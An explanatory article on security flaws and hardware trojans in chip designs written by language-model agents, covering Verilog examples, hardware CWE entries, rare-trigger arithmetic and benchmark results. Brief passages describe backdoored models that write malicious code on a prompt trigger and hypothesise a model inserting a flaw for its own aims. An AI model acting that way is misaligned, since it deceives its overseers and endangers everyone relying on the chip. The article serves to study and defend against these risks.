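# Hidden flaws and hardware trojans in chips designed by language-model agents

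## What are hardware bugs and trojans, and how do language models design chips?

A hardware bug is an unintended error in the design of a computer chip. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip, usually one that stays inactive until a rare condition occurs. Either can undermine every program on the machine, because all software depends on the hardware. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write the code that defines digital circuits, and software agents use these models to run the design tools. How far anyone can trust the resulting chip depends on how it gets from a written description to silicon and which flaws the checks along the way can catch.

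### From specification to silicon

A chip project begins with a specification, a document in ordinary language that sets out what the chip must do, such as which instructions a processor executes, how fast it runs, and how it exchanges data with memory. Designers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which is written in a hardware description language such as Verilog and specifies what a circuit stores and computes in each tick of its clock. Engineers use a simulator, a program that imitates the circuit tick by tick, to check its behaviour before it is built.

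In the next step, synthesis, software translates the RTL code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Engineers also check timing at this stage, because a signal that arrives after the next clock tick gives a wrong result. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out, after which nobody can change the logic. Most large products are systems-on-chip (SoCs), single chips that combine processors, memory, peripherals and often security blocks such as encryption engines.

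Bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin's 2026 report on a chip-designing agent from their company, Verkor. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

### A few lines of Verilog

The following module is a small register with a lock. Boot software uses registers like this to lock a setting, such as which part of memory is off limits, before other programs start.

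```verilog
module locked_register (
  input            clock, reset, write, lock,
  input      [7:0] data,
  output reg [7:0] value
);
  reg locked;
  always @(posedge clock)
    if (reset) begin
      value  <= 0;
      locked <= 0;
    end else begin
      if (lock)             locked <= 1;
      if (write && !locked) value  <= data;
    end
endmodule
```

The module has four one-bit inputs (clock, reset, write and lock), an eight-bit input called data and an eight-bit output called value. It also stores one bit, called locked. At each tick of the clock, if reset is on, the module sets value and locked to zero. Otherwise, it sets locked to one if lock is on, and it copies data into value if write is on and locked is zero.

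Verilog looks like a program, but its statements do not necessarily run one after another. The last two conditions take effect at the same instant, so if lock and write are both on in the same tick, the register still accepts the new data. A person who reads the lines in order, like software, would expect the lock to block the write. Krishna and colleagues saw language models make this kind of mistake, reasoning about Verilog as if it were sequential code, and suspect the cause is the large amount of software in the training data. In their project, this slowed the work on timing but did not stop the agent from producing a working design.

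### What a testbench checks, and what a proof adds

A testbench is code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and checks the outputs. For the register above, a testbench might write 5, confirm that the value is 5, turn on the lock, try to write 9, and confirm that the value is still 5. It checks the cases its author thought of, plus any random inputs the author adds. The register is small enough to test exhaustively, since its nine stored bits and eleven input bits (leaving out the clock) allow only about a million combinations. No computer could test a whole processor this way, because even a simple 32-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, has 31 general-purpose registers holding 992 bits, which gives 2^992 possible states.

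Formal verification avoids testing every input individually. An engineer writes a property as a machine-checkable assertion, such as "if locked is one and reset is off, value does not change at the next tick". A tool then either proves mathematically that the property holds for every possible input or returns a counterexample. The proof covers only that property, so the tool won't check the lock unless someone writes an assertion for it. On large designs, the tool may run out of time or memory before finishing.

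The survey of 604 participants behind Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that verification, or checking the design, takes roughly half of a chip project's time.

### The agent loop

Early users of language models in chip design asked for a piece of Verilog and pasted in the reply. An agent can also use the simulator and other design tools, and it works in a loop, writing code, running it, reading the errors and revising. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, distinguishes a fast inner loop, in which the agent uses the compiler's messages to remove syntax errors, from a slow outer loop, in which it uses simulation results to correct the logic.

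Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, went through these steps to build a small RISC-V processor from a 219-word requirements document:

1. It wrote a design proposal, and a second instance of the agent reviewed parts of it by tracing instructions through the processor cycle by cycle.
2. It wrote the RTL code module by module, with a testbench for each, and fixed each module until its testbench passed.
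3. It joined the modules and ran test programs on the whole processor, comparing registers and memory accesses with those of Spike, a reference simulator for RISC-V.
4. Where the two differed, it searched the recorded signals for the cause, changed the code and ran the tests again.
5. Once every program passed, it read the timing reports, revised the RTL code for speed and took the design through to layout.

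One of the bugs is an example of step 4. The agent found a register write that did not match Spike's and traced the mismatch to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and should have discarded it, but executed it instead.

After 12 hours without human help, the agent had laid out several versions of the processor, one of which met timing at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target. Krishna and colleagues report a layout file, not a manufactured chip, and the layout follows the rules of ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. They also found that the requirements had to be tight and measurable. When the document limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent counted cycles in its testbench and met the limit. Without that line, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. The 219-word document contains no security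 requirements.

In other projects, people still direct the agents. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, had agents extend a simple processor into one that can start three instructions per cycle and execute them out of order. A human set the goals, approved work and decided when to stop. For three of the improvements, the researchers recorded 11 human messages, 29 candidate designs and 115 simulations. They tried the best candidates on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. According to Zang and colleagues, as of December 2025 no language-model agent had taken an industrial-grade chip through tape-out without a human.

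### Why a flaw usually stays in the chip

Chip designs often still contain errors after tape-out. In a Siemens survey, only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey does not establish a cause. Most of these errors never reach a customer, because the company corrects the design and pays for another manufacturing run, but a weakness that no test exposes goes uncorrected into the product.

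Engineers usually regard hardware bugs as "unfixable" after a chip is deployed, according to *Theoretical Patchability Quantification for IP-Level Hardware Patching Designs* (2023). The paper studies an exception, in which designers add spare logic in advance so that they can later observe or override selected signals. Some processors also have microcode, a layer of small internal instructions that the manufacturer can update. As *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes it, the firmware or operating system loads the patch into a small on-chip memory each time the computer starts, and the processor then runs the patch in place of the affected instruction. An error in the division unit of Intel's Pentium in 1994 arguably pushed manufacturers to develop this update mechanism.

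Microcode patches cannot change a chip's circuits, though. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) calls them a "symptomatic" fix because they work around a fault in the hardwired logic without removing it, often slowing the processor considerably. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that let programs read data they should not reach, followed this pattern. They led to hundreds of hand-written software patches, according to *From Silicon to Boot Code* (2026), and manufacturing a corrected chip did not fix the processors already in use.

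Flaws are hardest to fix in the boot ROM, the unchangeable code that a chip runs first when it powers up. MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust* gives the example of the Nintendo Switch, whose Nvidia chip had a boot ROM error that let people run modified firmware. Nintendo could fix it only in newly made units. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports a similar flaw in iPhones. An attacker needs physical access to the device to exploit it, but no operating-system update can fully correct it.

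### Security bugs and the catalogue of hardware weaknesses

A security bug is an error that lets someone do what the design ought to prevent, such as reading a secret or changing a protected setting. Deleting `&& !locked` from the register above would create such a bug. The register would still store whatever software writes to it, so it would still pass a testbench that only writes values and reads them back. The lock is a security obligation, meaning a protection that a safe design needs even if its functional specification doesn't mention it.

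Real cases are less obvious. *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses* (Kanuparthi and Khattri, 2025) describes an SoC whose boot firmware can lock certain settings. The lock works, but software can clear it by programming the reset controller to reset the register that stores the lock. Organisers inserted this flaw for a bug-hunting competition. Each module in such a design can look correct on its own, because the weakness lies in how the reset controller and the lock interact.

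MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaw types. Until 2020 it covered software only. Intel researchers then worked with MITRE to add hardware entries, drawing on errors that Intel had found in its own products, and MITRE's *Hardware Design* view of the catalogue now lists 110 weaknesses in 13 categories. Each entry, a hardware CWE for short, has a number that researchers use to label what they find. MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) selects eleven, listed here by number and not by rank:

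| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-226 | Memory or a register passes to a new user with the old user's secrets still in it |
| CWE-1189 | Trusted and untrusted parts of an SoC share a resource without proper separation |
| CWE-1191 | The debug and test port lacks proper access control |
| CWE-1234 | Debug or other internal modes override locks |
| CWE-1247 | The chip lacks protection against deliberate disturbances of its voltage or clock |
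| CWE-1256 | Software can misuse hardware features such as power and clock controls |
| CWE-1260 | Protected memory regions overlap, which opens a way around the protection |
| CWE-1262 | Software can read or write control registers without the right permission |
| CWE-1300 | Power use, electromagnetic emissions or sound reveal secrets |
| CWE-1421 | Instructions that the processor starts and then abandons leave secrets in shared structures |
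| CWE-1423 | Programs share the processor's prediction records, and this exposes data |

Experts added five more that appear less clearly in public data, including two about lock bits and one about a module's outputs exposing intermediate results of encryption. Five of the eleven were also on the 2021 list, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Key Insights* (2025). The list is a guide to what people report, but a weak measure of how common each flaw is. Hardware vulnerability reports are scarce, so MITRE's *2025 CWE MIHW Methodology* (2025) combines them with expert opinion. Kanuparthi and Khattri observe that many reports do not clearly specify the root cause.

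### The parts of a hardware trojan

Academic work on hardware security long concentrated on trojans, and Kanuparthi and Khattri complained that it neglected unintentional weaknesses. A trojan usually consists of a trigger, the rare condition that activates it, and a payload, the harm it then does. *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts payloads by whether they change what the circuit computes, leak information, stop the chip from working or degrade its performance. An attacker can insert a trojan at any stage from specification to manufacturing. In RTL code, attackers often choose small, rarely active modules that tests cover poorly.

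*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) illustrates the textbook hardware trojan, in which a few gates compare the inputs with one fixed pattern. When the inputs match, a selector switches the output to secret data. Otherwise, the chip gives the correct output. Other triggers activate after a rare sequence of inputs or a long delay.

A trojan differs from a bug in being deliberate, and a netlist does not show intent. For example, a missing check could be an oversight or sabotage.

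### How a flaw gets in

Flaws usually get into a chip design by accident. A model, like a human engineer, leaves out a check that nobody asked for, and researchers have begun to measure how often this happens.

A person can also use a model to plant a trojan. Few people used to have the skill to attempt this, but that may be changing. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026), a review of the field, cites a competition in which entrants with minimal hardware expertise used AI agents to insert severe trojans.

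A poisoned model can write malicious code even when the user is honest. An attacker has planted examples in its training data so that it writes such code when the request contains a particular word or phrase, called a prompt trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. The prompt trigger affects the model while it writes the design, and is separate from the trojan trigger, which acts inside the finished chip.

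Third-party code is an older problem. Companies license many blocks of a system-on-chip (SoC) from other firms or take them from open-source projects, and a block can meet its specification while also doing something else. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has an entry for relying on insufficiently trustworthy components. An agent that fetches and connects such blocks inherits whatever they contain, including extra behavior that its own testbenches aren't designed to look for.

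Finally, a model might insert a flaw in pursuit of its own aims, with no attacker involved. This is a hypothesis, and it is not among the threats that Knechtel and colleagues review in detail, which are poisoned models, benchmark answers leaking into training data, misuse through disguised requests, and leaks of proprietary designs.

For testing, the main difference between an accidental bug and a trojan is that somebody hid the trojan. A bug may happen to appear only under a rare condition, but the maker of a trojan can choose a condition that the tests are unlikely to produce.

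### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a trojan activates when one specific 32-bit value appears at an input. Each random test has a 1 in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) chance of hitting that value, so finding it takes 2^32 tests on average. At one million tests a second, that is about 72 minutes. There is still a 37% chance that the value has not come up by then, and a 99% chance of hitting it takes about five and a half hours of testing, which can be done overnight.

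Every additional bit doubles the wait. A specific 64-bit value takes 2^64 tests on average, which at the same speed is about 585,000 years.

One million tests a second is a generous figure for simulation. Itoh and Kadomoto needed 3.91 hours to simulate about 11 seconds of their processor's work at 130 MHz, or roughly 100,000 clock cycles a second. If every cycle could carry one random test, the average waits would be:

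| Speed | One 32-bit value | One 64-bit value |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 a second (their simulation) | 12 hours | 5.8 million years |
| 1 million a second | 72 minutes | 585,000 years |
| 130 million a second (their FPGA) | 33 seconds | 4,500 years |

Faster hardware can test every value of the 32-bit trigger but only a small fraction of the values of the 64-bit one. Triggers that depend on a delay are also hard to reach in simulation. A counter set to fire after 2^40 clock cycles would do so in about 18 minutes on a 1 GHz chip, but a simulation running at 100,000 cycles a second would take 127 days to reach that point.

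Accidental flaws can also appear only after a chip has run for some time. One candidate in the Tokyo project, with a new scheme for predicting branches, beat its predecessor in a 10-iteration test of a benchmark but needed about 10% more cycles in the full run of 8,000. The agents' analysis showed that the processor had entered a slower state at iteration 238 and never left it. This was a loss of speed, not a security flaw, but the short test had missed it.

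The arithmetic shows that random testing cannot rule trojans out, but other methods may still detect a trojan with a 64-bit trigger. A reviewer may notice a comparison with an odd constant, a coverage tool may report logic that no test activated, and a formal proof covers every input value, including the trigger, provided that someone has stated the property that the payload violates.

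## How often does hardware code written by language models contain security weaknesses?

Gadde, Kumar and colleagues at Infineon, a German chipmaker, made the first large count in *All Artificial, Less Intelligence* (2024). They wrote 30 short design requests, three for each of ten hardware CWEs, ranging from a register with a lock bit to a password checker. They sent each request 500 times to each of four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Text-Davinci-003, LLaMA and Perplexity AI), which produced 60,000 designs in SystemVerilog, an extended version of Verilog. For each request they wrote assertions that a safe design should satisfy, then used a formal verification tool to check every design against them.

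Gadde and colleagues found that about 60% of the designs were vulnerable. Text-Davinci-003 did best on the basic requests, where 59% of its designs passed, and LLaMA did worst on the intermediate ones, where 14% passed. Pass rates averaged 30% across the four models and three levels of difficulty, which implies an average failure rate of about 70%. They don't explain why this is higher than the 60% they found vulnerable, but designs that did not compile may account for part of the difference.

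For example, one request asked for a pair of registers, the second of them reserved, to test for CWE-1209, in which reserved bits still work in the finished product. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote one version that returns zero when software reads the reserved register, which passed the assertion check, and another that returns the stored data, which failed. The passing version still stores whatever software writes to the reserved address, which the assertion evidently did not cover. This does little harm in such a small module because nothing else there uses the stored value.

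The 60% figure is a poor estimate for hardware code in general because every request was chosen to invite a particular weakness. Some requests also stated the protection the design needed. One asked for a queue that accepts data only when a security signal is on, so a design that ignored the signal did not follow the request. The figure counts such designs together with ones that left out a protection the request never mentioned.

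The share of designs found to have weaknesses also depends heavily on the checks used. In *Trusting the Machine*, Ibnat, Calzada and colleagues asked seven commercial models for three controller circuits, once with a plain request and once with a request that named weaknesses to avoid, which produced 42 designs. Their checks for 15 general hardware CWEs failed only 2.05% of the time. A second tool applied nine rules for finite-state machines, which are circuits that step through a fixed set of states. One rule, for example, forbids states that the circuit can never reach. In all, 74% of the designs had at least one problem. The published breakdown implies about 49 problems in total. If the 2.05% is a share of individual checks, the general checks account for only about 13 of them and would have passed most of the designs on their own. Ibnat and colleagues acknowledge that not every design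 they tested is security-critical in isolation.

### A lock with a second way in

Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *HardSecBench*, measure function and security separately, and they open with a case where the two come apart. A model wrote a configuration register with write-once protection, meaning that the first write should fix the setting until the next reset. The register also has a second interface for direct memory access (DMA), the mechanism by which other parts of a chip move data without going through the processor. Reduced to a few lines, the flawed logic looks like this:

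```verilog
if (cpu_write && !locked) begin
  value  <= cpu_data;
  locked <= 1;
end else if (dma_write)
  value  <= dma_data;
```

The first write from the processor stores a value and sets the lock, and later processor writes have no effect. The DMA branch doesn't check the lock, so anything that can start a DMA transfer can still change the setting. Adding `&& !locked` to that branch would prevent this.

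A testbench that only writes values and reads them back would also pass this register, and the DMA write would appear to be a working feature. To expose the flaw, a test has to write through the processor, then write a different value through DMA, and check that the second write did not change the register. An engineer would think of that test only after realising that the lock should apply to both interfaces.

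The flaw belongs under MITRE's *CWE-1224*, the catalogue entry for poorly restricted write-once fields. Designers commonly make settings write-once to stop software from modifying them, according to the GCVE vulnerability database's copy of the entry, *Improper Restriction of Write-Once Bit Fields*. The flaw also fits CWE-1299, which covers an unguarded alternative path to something protected. Gadde and colleagues tested that weakness with a write-protected memory that has two input interfaces. Since one mistake can fit several entries, counts by CWE number are approximate.

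### How the benchmark works

HardSecBench has 924 tasks, 599 in Verilog and 325 in C for firmware, the low-level software that controls hardware directly. The tasks cover 76 CWE entries. Each task has separate lists of functional and security requirements. The model under test receives only the functional list, but the tests check its code against both.

Chen and colleagues did not write the tasks by hand. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced them in four steps:

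1. One agent turned a CWE definition into a scenario of one or two sentences.
2. A second, the Architect, expanded the scenario into a full specification with the two lists of requirements.
3. A third, the Expert, wrote a reference design that should satisfy both lists. A fourth, the Tester, worked from the same specification without seeing the design, and wrote one harness (a small test program) for each requirement.
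4. A fifth, the Arbiter, examined the results of running the harnesses on the reference design. When a check failed, it used the execution record to decide whether the specification, the design or the harness was at fault, and sent that part back for revision until every check passed.

Keeping the Expert and the Tester separate matters because a harness that copies the quirks of one design will pass that design but be little use for checking others.

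Chen and colleagues then discarded 246 tasks that missed either of two thresholds. First, a task's harnesses had to exercise at least 80% of the reference code. The surviving tasks average 92.5%, although coverage for Verilog was estimated by reading the code, not measured during simulation. Second, the harnesses had to catch at least half of five deliberately damaged copies of the reference design, for example with a condition reversed or an assignment deleted. On average they caught 70.2%. Domain experts also audited 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that they largely met the quality criteria.

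The scores count requirements, not whole designs. The functional pass rate is the share of functional requirements that a model's code meets, and the security pass rate is the same for security requirements. Because a model gives different answers to the same request, Chen and colleagues draw n answers per task and compute Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers picked at random from the n meets a given requirement. If c of the n answers meet it, then

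Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all requirements.

Suppose a model writes the lock register five times, and the task has two security requirements. Two of the five answers block a second write from the processor, and none blocks a write through DMA. Pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 40% for the first requirement and 0% for the second, an average of 20%. For Pass@2, three of the ten possible pairs contain no good answer for the first requirement, so it scores 70% and the average is 35%. For Pass@5, the first requirement scores 100%, the second still scores 0%, and the average is 50%. More attempts raise the score only for requirements the model sometimes meets. A high Pass@5 doesn't guarantee that any one answer is safe, since different answers may meet different requirements.

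### Results by model

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models in two settings. In the first, each model had one attempt, in which it could fix compiler errors up to three times but never saw a test result. Claude Opus 4.5 met 91.7% of the functional requirements and 37.5% of the security requirements, and no model reached 43% on security.

The second setting is closer to how a design agent works. After each version, GPT-5.1 pointed out functional failures and suggested fixes, but gave no feedback on security. The model could revise its code up to five times. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 97.1% on function and 42.9% on security. The table shows scores in percent for a selection of models. The last column is the security score for Pass@5, also with feedback.

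| Model | Function, one attempt | Security, one attempt | Function, with feedback | Security, with feedback | Security, Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.9 | 42.5 | 97.7 | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 91.7 | 40.0 | 97.3 | 45.8 | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.7 | 37.5 | 97.1 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.3 | 32.1 | 97.0 | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 35.9 | 95.4 | 44.4 | 50.3 |
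| Qwen3-Max | 84.1 | 30.7 | 93.2 | 37.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | 30.1 | 95.3 | 40.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 73.7 | 28.1 | 95.9 | 39.6 | 46.3 |
| Average of all 18 | 86.5 | 34.5 | 96.0 | 41.5 | 48.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe the security gain from feedback as small. It averaged 7.0 percentage points, not much less than the functional gain of 9.5, but feedback removed only about 11% of the security failures, compared with about 70% of the functional failures.

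The models that began with the weakest code gained most on security. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose by 11.5 points, compared with 3.6 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This is probably because some first-attempt security failures came from modules that didn't work at all, and those failures disappeared once the modules worked. The feedback setting is therefore the fairer measure of whether a model adds protections by itself, and the models score close together in that setting. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scores 40.6%, 2.3 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, which does far better on general coding tests.

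Sampling more answers did not improve security much either. With five tries (Pass@5), every model met nearly every functional requirement at least once, but Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 42.9% to 45.7% on security. GPT-5.1 gained about eight points but still missed 46% of the security requirements in all five tries. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the failures are systematic. This fits the DMA example, where a model that doesn't connect the lock with the second interface will probably miss it again.

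### Where the weaknesses are

Averaged over models, the security pass rate was 44.93% on the Verilog tasks and 38.31% on the firmware tasks. Chen and colleagues regard this gap as small and infer that the language itself is not the main problem. The comparison is loose, however, because the tasks differ as well as the languages.

The 76 weaknesses fall into 12 broader categories. Without security hints, models scored highest on integration issues and issues that involve physical access to the chip, and lowest on power, clock, thermal and reset issues and on memory and storage. Many of the failures involved behaviour over time, such as a state machine that ends up in an inconsistent state, or signals that pass between parts of a chip running on different clocks. The high integration score may overstate how well models would do on a full SoC, where connecting parts correctly is much harder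 than in a small exercise.

### Reminders and specialised models

The low scores could mean that models can't write the protections or that they don't write them unless asked. To find out, Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark with three kinds of prompt: one with only the functional requirements, one that added a general reminder about security, and one that named specific classes of vulnerability. Several of the closed models improved noticeably with the general reminder, and improved more when the prompt named the classes. Smaller open models barely improved even then.

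When prompts gave only functional requirements, a model's security score had no significant correlation with its general coding ability. With either kind of hint, models that were better at coding also wrote more secure hardware. So the stronger models could write protections that they left out when given only functional requirements. The third kind of request names the relevant class of weakness, though, and a designer who can do that in advance has already done part of the security review.

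Naming a weakness in the prompt can also fail to prevent it. Ibnat and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an eight-bit counter and named integer overflow as a weakness to avoid. The model changed the counter's behavior so that it stopped at its maximum value, but did not fix the faulty overflow reporting. They also asked for an arithmetic unit with overflow detection, and the resulting design did not flag signed overflow.

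The most favourable figure comes from *SecV* (Fan et al., 2025), which had models draw on a knowledge graph built from the hardware CWE entries while they wrote Verilog. Of the designs that worked, 82.6% were free of the specified weakness. This figure can't be compared with the 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, because it excludes designs that failed their functional tests and covers only a weakness specified in advance.

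Training a model further on hardware code helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that two specialised families, CodeV-R1 and RTLCoder, had better security scores on the Verilog tasks than the general models they were built from, even without hints. CodeV-R1 kept improving in both function and security as the hints became more explicit. RTLCoder improved only slightly on security, did best with the general reminder, and got worse on both measures when the request named vulnerability classes. Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to follow a specification as its security requirements grow more complex.

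### How far to trust the figures

A single model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the benchmark's tasks, reference designs and tests. The Arbiter's loop makes these agree, but they could agree on a mistake. Experts audited about a ninth of the tasks, and Chen and colleagues give no more precise result for the audit than "largely". Gemini 3 Pro Preview also came first in the one-attempt setting on both function and security. It is a strong model and might have come first anyway, but it may also do better on requirements written in its own style.

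The check with damaged designs is weaker evidence for the security harnesses than for the functional ones. A damaged copy counted as caught if it failed any harness, and the damage consisted of generic errors, such as a swapped operator, that a functional harness can often detect. A task could therefore stay in the benchmark with a security harness that catches very little, which would make models look safer than they are. A security harness could also make models look less safe than they are. Models are not given the security requirements, so a model might protect a setting in a way that the harness counts as a failure, for instance by clearing a register where the harness requires the old value to remain. Without a full manual review, it is hard to know which kind of error is more common.

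Most tasks have several requirements, so the share of designs that meet all of their security requirements is probably lower than the scores in the table. The scores apply to code where security matters, because each task began from a known weakness. They don't measure the share of all generated Verilog that is unsafe, since many ordinary modules, such as an adder inside a larger block, have no secret to protect and no lock to enforce.

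The designs tested are also small. The Infineon designs average 37 lines, and a model can write the code for each HardSecBench task in one reply. Designs this small can't contain a flaw that spans several blocks, like the lock that software clears through the reset controller. Ordinary simulation also can't detect leaks through power use. Larger designs have more interfaces, and so more chances for a branch like the unguarded DMA write. That is a reason to expect worse results on them, but these studies did not measure it.

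Neither Gadde and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues gave their tasks to human engineers, so their results don't show how models compare with people. An engineer who received only the functional list might also leave the DMA branch open, and in a company the protections would often come from a separate security document or a reviewer. The results do show that the functional list is not enough for a model.

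*Unsaid, Unsafe?* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models than HardSecBench does, including GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. On tasks drawn from real SoC code, it reports functional pass rates of 73–79% and security pass rates of 14–35%. The lower numbers don't show that models have become less safe, because the tasks differ and *Unsaid, Unsafe?* counts a design as secure only if it passes every security assertion, while HardSecBench gives credit for each requirement separately.

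## Why do agents that test their own designs miss security flaws?

An agent that tests its own design works in a loop, revising the design until no tests fail. Whether this also removes security flaws depends on where the tests come from. If the agent derives them from a functional specification that doesn't call for some protection, a design without that protection passes every test. The agent then has no failure to fix, however many times it repeats the loop. Yang and colleagues turned this argument into a definition, built a benchmark around that definition and tested two agent systems on it.

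### Specifications that leave protections out

For a weakness w in the CWE catalogue, Yang and colleagues write O_w for the set of security obligations that a design must meet to be free of it. They call a specification s security-incomplete with respect to w if at least one of those obligations doesn't follow from it:

Incomplete(s, w) ⇔ O_w contains an obligation that content(s) does not entail

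Here content(s) means all the constraints that follow logically from the specification, however it is worded. If the specification requires a buffer to read as zero after every operation, content(s) includes the requirement to clear it, even if the word "security" never appears.

Functional tests therefore can't expose the gap. If the specification doesn't entail an obligation, some possible design meets the whole specification and still violates the obligation. A valid functional test has to accept every design that meets the specification, including this one, so adding more such tests doesn't help. Some of the agents that Zang and colleagues survey use formal checks as well as simulation to correct logic errors. Formal checks have the same limit if an agent takes its properties from the functional specification, because those properties won't include the missing obligation.

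The design may still be secure. A model may add the protection without being asked, because its training data contained similar modules that had it, or it may write a test that goes beyond the specification. Finding out how often this happens requires measurement.

### A message left in a register

MITRE's *CWE-226* covers sensitive data that stays in a resource when someone else gets to use it. One of its examples is a block for AES, a standard encryption algorithm, from a deliberately flawed SoC made for the 2021 Hack@DAC bug-hunting competition. The block keeps the 128-bit message in four registers that software can read over an on-chip bus. Reduced to one register, the logic looks like this:

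```verilog
always @(posedge clock)
  if (reset)      message <= 0;
  else if (write) message <= data;
```

The circuit clears the message at reset but not after encrypting it, so the next program to use the block may be able to read the previous program's message.

Yang and colleagues list three obligations for a module that stores secrets:

1. It overwrites every element that holds a secret before the operation completes.
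2. It does this after an error or an abort as well as after a success.
3. It doesn't expose leftover values on its ports between completion and the next write.

None of these flaws affects the encrypted output, so a flawed block passes a typical functional testbench, which loads a key and a message, starts the encryption and compares the output with the known answer. MITRE recommends a test in which an engineer writes a known pattern to the sensitive location, triggers the location's release and then reads it back. If the pattern is still there, the block fails.

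MITRE's fix adds a branch that clears the registers when the encrypted output is ready, which in the reduced version means putting `else if (done) message <= 0;` before the write. This clears the message after a successful encryption. But if the block also allows an encryption to stop early, `done` is never set and the message stays in the register. A designer who knows the weakness by name can therefore still miss part of it.

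Security protections can also make functional tests fail. A testbench that checks the bus by reading the message back after encryption would pass the flawed register and fail the corrected one. An agent guided only by test failures might then remove the protection.

### Where designers record protections

OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs a security chip, requires the designers of every block to list its countermeasures in a machine-readable configuration file, which is part of the security sign-off. Yang and colleagues counted 31 blocks with such a file, 28 of which list countermeasures. All 283 countermeasures appear in these files, rather than only in the functional description.

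Yang and colleagues conclude from this count that most obligations never reach a model that receives only the functional text. The count doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it shows that the configuration files are the complete record but not how many countermeasures the functional descriptions also mention. The conclusion is still plausible, given the kind of countermeasures involved. For example, OpenTitan's *Comportability Definition and Specification* suggests that if interference pushes a state machine into an invalid state, the machine should move to an error state and stay there until reset. The circuit never enters the invalid state in normal operation, so a functional description can leave this out without seeming incomplete.

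Giving the agent the configuration file would help only partly. The sample list in Open Se Cura, an open-source hardware project that hosts a copy of OpenTitan's checklist, has entries such as "Bus integrity check" and "Shadow reset logic". These are names of protections, but a designer still has to work out which signals they apply to. The other three projects from which Yang and colleagues took designs have no such file.

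### A benchmark with the protections removed

The benchmark, SecRTL-Gen, contains 98 designs from OpenTitan, the Hack@DAC 2021 chip and two open-source RISC-V projects, CVA6 and PULP. Yang and colleagues chose modules that run in isolation and whose protections are visible from outside, through the module's ports. They wrote each case in Verilog, SystemVerilog, VHDL and Python (through a hardware library called Amaranth), which makes 392 tasks. The designs cover five weakness families:

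| Weakness | Designs |
|---|---|
| CWE-226, secrets left in a reused resource | 26 |
| CWE-1256, software misuse of hardware features | 26 |
| CWE-1189, poor separation of shared resources | 23 |
| CWE-1262, poor access control on registers | 16 |
| CWE-1260, overlapping protected memory regions | 7 |

The model receives a specification of the ports, reset behaviour and functional rules that deliberately leaves out the protections. One testbench checks that the design works, and another attempts the relevant misuse, such as reading a buffer after a transaction or accessing a register from an unauthorised privilege level. Three engineers with at least three years of industry experience independently reviewed every case and settled their disagreements by discussion, which is a more thorough check than HardSecBench's partial audit.

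Each of the five models attempted every task five times. When prompts contained only the functional specification, functional pass rates were 73–79% and security pass rates were 14–35%. The share of designs that passed both, the joint pass rate, averaged 19.0%.

Some of the designs that passed the security tests didn't work. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had a security pass rate of 14.5%, but only 8.4% of its designs passed both the security and functional tests, so about four in ten of its secure designs failed their functional tests. This joint rate is the better measure because a broken module can pass a security test simply by never storing the secret it could leak. Across the five models, only about a quarter of the working designs were also secure.

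### What changes when the prompt mentions security

Yang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first contained only the functional specification. In the second, they told the model to write a security analysis before the code, with no outside information. In the third, they named the weakness, giving the number and description of the matching CWE entry, and asked the model to work out the obligations from it. This prompt is meant as an upper bound on what such a hint can achieve. The table compares the first and third prompts, in percent.

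| Model | Function, plain | Function, named | Security, plain | Security, named | Both, plain | Both, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.2 | 60.7 | 35.4 | 59.6 | 31.5 | 52.2 |
| Mimo-v2.5-Pro | 74.2 | 62.1 | 28.7 | 63.5 | 24.8 | 54.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 16.1 | 48.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 17.6 | 55.8 | 14.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 73.4 | 58.0 | 14.5 | 61.4 | 8.4 | 50.0 |

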